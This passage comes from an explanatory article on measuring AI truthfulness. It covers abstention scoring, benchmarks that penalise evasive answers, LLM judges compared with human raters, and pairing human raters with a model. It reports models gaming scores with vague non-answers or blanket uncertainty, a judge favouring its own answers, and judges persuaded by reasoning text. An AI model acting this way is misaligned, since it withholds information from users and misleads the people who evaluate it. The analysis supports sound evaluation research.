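The same paper compares two smaller models. o4-mini answered correctly 20.6% of the time and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, but o4-mini also answered incorrectly 76.8% of the time, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. When the prompt told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%. It had scored lower in the ordinary test because it declined to answer more often.

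The researchers acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be, and that three categories leave out answers like "I would guess...". "I don't know" is a good response from a model that is answering trivia from memory and doesn't know the fact. But if a calendar assistant has found an event's title in the calendar, a vague response only withholds it, and there is little reason to give it credit.

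### Rewarding silence in training

A rule that gives full credit for uncertainty can change a model's behaviour as well as its score if it is used in training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty, and 0 for an incorrect answer. This reward applies the same standard as the truthfulness question, and a model could earn it in full by always expressing uncertainty instead of answering.

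The trained model didn't go that far. On a set of questions called PopQA, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong. Out of every 100 questions, it answered about 18 correctly and 27 incorrectly and declined 55, so a truthfulness score that accepts uncertainty would be about 73%. (The counts are calculated from the published percentages.)

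### What benchmarks do now

Several current benchmarks check whether a response is both true and complete enough. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, test whether models' long responses stick to a document in the prompt. They noticed that a model could score highly by giving short, evasive responses. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is true to the document but gives no reasons.

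The benchmark therefore counts a response as inaccurate if all three of its language-model judges decide that it doesn't meet the request. This lowered scores by 1% to 5% and reversed the order of the top two models. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8 to 82.9, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental fell from 85.6 to 83.6. The gaps between the two models before and after the change are well within the margins of error, so the reversal matters less than the general drop.

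In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), people write a list of facts for each question about an image and mark the essential ones. A response is accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. GPT-5 mini would have ranked first if the benchmark had measured only how well systems avoid contradictions, where it scored 65.1%, but it came fifth on accuracy with 41.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on accuracy and fifth on avoiding contradictions.

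Reporting one number on its own can still mislead. In December 2026, two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' benchmark, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, at 8%. In June, a model with about a billion parameters had led with a rate of 1%. Models that small know relatively little, so they can only get such low rates by declining most of the questions they can't answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, explains why declining can be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows some has to work out how sure it is.

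The model with the best net score, Claude Fable 5.2, got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67. It must have answered about 12% incorrectly, which makes its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining 21% that it answered incorrectly, about 57%. This calculation uses rounded figures and assumes that partial answers don't affect the net score. The rate is high because the model had few questions left to decline. Net scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark first appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the leader had 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The questions have changed since, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

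### Which answers are vague?

All of these schemes need a rule for telling a vague answer from a wrong or incomplete one. Under the grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026), an answer that is "too vague to make a factual claim" is graded as not attempted, but an incomplete answer is graded as incorrect. If the gold response names an event, "Looks like it" would probably be graded as incorrect, because it makes a claim but is incomplete. The same words would count as truthful under the calendar study's question. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of SimpleQA, reports that its automatic graders often disagreed about whether certain kinds of answer counted as attempts.

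Partial answers are especially hard to classify. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The vaguer answer is less likely to be wrong, and leaving out the day may be a sensible way to show uncertainty. "Sometime in autumn" is enough for someone who wants to know roughly when a retreat is, but not for someone booking a flight.

### Asking raters about omissions

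Researchers who evaluate a dialogue system could add a fourth question: "Has the virtual assistant left out information that the user needs?" Raters would need the request and the database to answer it, as they do for truthfulness. Asking what the user "needs" requires less of a response than asking what the user "would like". Giving raters a list of essential facts for each request would make their judgements more consistent. For the question about last March, the list might include the event's title and date but not its end time. For a booking, it should include the name of the person invited, so that "Done" fails even when the booking is correct.

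Researchers should draw the list of essential facts from the request and the calendar rather than from the gold response, because gold responses vary in detail. They should also limit how much a system can gain by including more information. An assistant that read out the whole calendar would cover every essential fact, but the user would have to search the response for the one that mattered.

Responses then fall into four groups: true and complete, true but incomplete, false but otherwise complete, and both false and incomplete. In the inspection of 100 responses, this grouping would have separated the 12 untruths that constrained decoding replaced without omitting anything from the 7 that it replaced with a shorter response.

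## Can language models replace human raters of truthfulness?

Researchers who need thousands of ratings increasingly get them from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate responses in place of a person. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, traced this change in 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers used LLM judges before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. Between 2020 and 2025, the share that used human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

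Yang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for factors such as year and task, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation, so judges haven't simply replaced human raters. But only 254 of the 679 papers with a judge (37%) reported comparing its ratings with human ones. Another 179 had both kinds of rating but didn't compare them, although in about three-quarters of these, people and the judge had rated at least one of the same criteria.

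In the studies that compared LLM judges with people, the median correlation was moderately high for overall quality, but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. Yang and colleagues' discussion gives no comparable figure for truth, although truth was the second most common criterion for LLM judges. They recommend LLM judges for factual accuracy only if researchers validate them, and call the evidence on judging summaries against their sources thin. Their category for truth also combines "factuality" with "factual consistency", which usually means agreement with a source. We have to look at individual tests to find out how well LLM judges rate truth.

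### Setting up a judge for one question

A language model judge needs much the same things as a human rater: a question, any source of truth the question requires, and instructions on what to ignore. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare pairs of texts on fluency and relevance, and published the prompts they used in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*.

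The fluency prompt defines each point on a five-point scale by how much the text's problems hinder a reader. It then lists what doesn't count, including relevance, length and formality, and instructs the judge, "Do not penalize false, implausible, or unsupported claims when judging fluency." The relevance prompt also excludes ordinary factual errors, unless the user asked for verifiable information. The judge must write a short assessment of each text before scoring it, and it rates every pair in both orders, in case it scores the first text higher.

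Such instructions may not be enough. Hosking and colleagues gave similar ones to people, who still reported extra factual errors in irrelevant responses. To check their judge, Anand and colleagues had one team member rate 60 pairs. The person and the judge preferred the same type of text in all six comparisons, but in one of them the judge's average relevance scores differed by 0.74 points and the person's didn't differ at all. This check doesn't show whether the judge ignored false claims. A direct test would be to give the judge the same sentence with a right date and a wrong date, and see whether the fluency score changes.

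It is safer to withhold information that the judge doesn't need. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn database facts into sentences, then used separate prompts to rate fluency and faithfulness to the facts. The fluency judge saw only the sentence and a list of the names and values in the data. The list was there so that the judge wouldn't treat unusual names as mistakes, but the judge couldn't use it to check whether the sentence connected the names and values correctly.

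For a calendar assistant, the truthfulness prompt could supply the calendar and the timestamp and ask whether the response contains any incorrect information. It would also tell the model judge to treat the calendar as correct and to ignore grammar and tone. The grammar prompt would contain only the response. Separating the questions costs much less with a model judge than with people, because it only takes another short prompt.

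### What the judge can see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't contain the answer. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in any of three runs. When also given the passages, the judge identified one that gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

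The researchers then tested three judges on claims that people had already checked against documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The judges' prices differed at least tenfold, but even the worst judge with the document did far better than the best one without it.

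Balanced accuracy also determines how much of a real difference between two systems an evaluation would detect. By the earlier correction for rater errors, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by twice the balanced accuracy minus one. If one system were really 19 points more truthful than another, judges with the document would report a gap of 10 or 11 points, and judges without it only 2 or 3. The calendar study's crowdworkers, by the earlier estimate, reported about 9. (This calculation assumes that a judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both systems. The tasks also differ, and a claim about a document may be harder to check than a calendar date.)

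Giving the judge more material can make its judgments worse. In a test by Kumar and colleagues on news summaries, giving the judge the article improved its precision (the share of the errors it flags that are real), but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. A reference helped on questions with a single answer. Calendar responses can be true without containing the same details as the gold response, so a developer should test the judge with the calendar alone before adding the gold response.

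Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. On some texts, a small model trained only to decide whether one text follows from another did about as well as the LLM judge. It found 92.7% of errors, compared with the judge's 91.5%, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it was little better than guessing on summaries, which paraphrase their sources.

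A judge without the source can make responses worse if a system acts on its feedback. In one experiment, models revised their responses after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the user's instructions, and the share of instructions they followed fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise without feedback, the share rose to 87%.

### How well do judges agree with people?

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues tested 11 models on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items. On questions with fixed categories, such as yes or no, GPT-4o's average kappa with people was only 0.28, but its agreement varied widely between datasets. On QAGS, which contains judgements of whether summaries are consistent with news articles, its kappa was 0.72, almost as high as a single person's agreement with the group (0.74). On two questions about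 chat responses from the Topical Chat dataset, GPT-4o scored 0.05, compared with 0.58 for a single person.

So a language model can do poorly as a judge on average and still be good at checking text against a source. But in the tests that used rating scales, the models agreed less with experts than with non-experts. They also agreed less with people about machine-written text than about human-written text, which matters when evaluating dialogue systems. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend validating a model on each task before using it as a judge.

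Those models are now out of date, but several recent studies have tested newer ones. Kochelka and colleagues rated faithfulness to database facts themselves and compared model judges' ratings with their own. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) had Claude Fable 5.1 label answers to geographic questions against a supplied brief. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and three graduate annotators graded factual answers from four models.

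| Judge | What it rated | Same rating as people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Sentences against database facts | 70.4% | 0.76 |
| Kimi K3 | Sentences against database facts | 71.3% | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | Sentences against database facts | 48.1% | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Answers against a brief | 85.0% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Factual answers | 90.1% to 93.4% | 0.82 to 0.88 |

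The first three rows use a five-point scale, on which exact matches are harder to get, and a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Their results come from 108 texts that the researchers hadn't used to improve the judge's prompt.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. For example, in 88 cases Perez's human annotator accepted general remarks such as "convenience stores offer limited fresh produce" as reasonable inferences from the brief, while the judge classed them as outside knowledge. Clearer instructions might settle these disagreements but could also change the scores.

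### When good agreement hides a problem

Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models describe data less faithfully when it contradicts real-world facts. They altered some of the data, for example by dating the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. A faithful sentence has to repeat that date, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the real date, 1620.

Altering the facts lowered faithfulness by only 0.05 points on the five-point scale in Kimi K3's ratings, but by 0.18 points in DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's ratings of the same sentences. Researchers who used only DeepSeek could have concluded that models are much less faithful to data that contradicts what they learned in training. Checking DeepSeek's general agreement with human raters wouldn't have revealed the problem, because 81% of its scores in the main validation sample were within one point of the human score.

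Even Kimi K3 had a bias larger than the effect it was measuring. It scored sentences about real facts 0.35 points higher than people did, but sentences about altered facts only 0.16 points higher. Researchers who use a language model to compare two systems therefore have to check the model's errors on each system separately.

As with human raters, agreement can also be high simply because nearly all the responses are true. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge and the researchers labelled whether 105 responses from recent models were faithful descriptions. They agreed on 102, but the judge labelled every response faithful, so it missed all three that the researchers considered inaccurate. Its kappa, calculated from these counts, is 0. Three errors are too few to estimate a miss rate, so a validation sample needs extra false responses. Researchers can plant errors or, like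 Kochelka and colleagues, include texts that an earlier judge scored low.

### Does seeing the reasoning help?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge could read it for clues about whether the answer is correct. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this with 500 factual questions, of which Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% correctly. Ten judges with no source to consult rated each answer with and without its reasoning.

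The researchers classed GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges, and seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 families as weak ones. With the reasoning, all seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers, and all three strong judges accepted fewer. The table shows two weak judges followed by the three strong ones. (The percentages are calculated from the published results.)

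| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without reasoning | With reasoning | Right answers rejected, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The strong judges also became more likely to reject right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but only because most of the answers were wrong. If half of them had been right, with the same error rates, its accuracy would have fallen from about 81% to 74%. On a second set of questions, which required combining several facts, DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 76.8% when it saw the reasoning.

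Strong judges were also open to persuasion. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, every judge accepted more of them after reading its reasoning.

Tu and colleagues then inserted true but irrelevant statements at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of the answers, down from 48.6% with the original reasoning. The answers were the same and the added statements were true, so the judge was responding to how coherent the text was. Human raters are similarly swayed by assertive wording. In a calendar evaluation, the judge should have access to the calendar, and there is little reason to show it the assistant's reasoning.

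### Cost, consistency and shared errors

There are strong practical reasons to use language models as judges. Yang and colleagues used them to extract information from 14,171 papers and report a total cost of about $50. Kochelka and colleagues rated 648 texts themselves and used Kimi K3 to rate all 102,492. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with their ratings on both of their samples, but they found it too expensive for the full set.

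Language model judges are also fairly consistent. When Kochelka and colleagues reran the same prompt on 540 texts, Kimi K3 changed 8.9% of its scores and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview changed 11.1%. But a consistent judge can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, which makes a biased result look precise.

The main objection is that language models used as judges may share errors with the systems they rate. If two models learned the same false claim, one may state it and the other may rate it as true. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a study of automated debate, found that leading judges often agreed strongly with one another, partly because some came from the same model family. Accuracy estimates based on this consensus didn't reliably match the official results. The largest mismatch was on Grice's maxim of quality, under which speakers should say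 only what they believe to be true and have evidence for.

A judge might also be lenient towards its own answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6 Sol rated all four models slightly more favourably than the human annotators did, by 1.4 points on average. The gap was largest for its own answers, at 2.0 points. The difference is small and could be due to chance, and the judge still ranked the models in the same order as people did.

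Knowledge shared by the judge and the assistant matters less for a calendar, because no model has learned a stranger's appointments. But both could still misread "Sunday the 3rd" in the same way. Bavaresco and colleagues point out that a judge and human raters may also have the same biases, so their agreement doesn't fully prove that the judge is right. Comparing the judge with experts or testing it on planted errors can provide a more independent check.

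### Combining people and models

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and a model check facts better together than separately. They used 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. Skilled human raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. A specially trained model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its most common verdict became its rating, and the share of valid runs with that verdict became its confidence.

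The model rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Online workers, who could also do research on the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the workers' votes for those sentences and the model's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

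The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the low-confidence sentences. Without help, individuals were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with the selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other form of help improved accuracy significantly.

People relied too much on the model when they saw its reasoning and verdict along with the evidence. When the verdict was right, they were right about 85% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. People who saw only the search results and quotations did better than those without help when the model was right (79.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%).

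The combined accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who had seen the quotations. Practice may explain part of this gain, because workers from earlier rounds could take part again. Individuals without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly in the final round, up from 75.1% in the first. By then the quotations made no significant difference, and seeing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

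This arrangement leaves the model's confident mistakes uncorrected. People didn't review the sentences on which its confidence was above 62%, and it was wrong about roughly 8% of those, as calculated from the published figures. In a calendar evaluation, people could check every response on which a judge's repeated verdicts differ, plus a random sample of the rest. They should see the relevant days of the calendar but not the judge's verdict.
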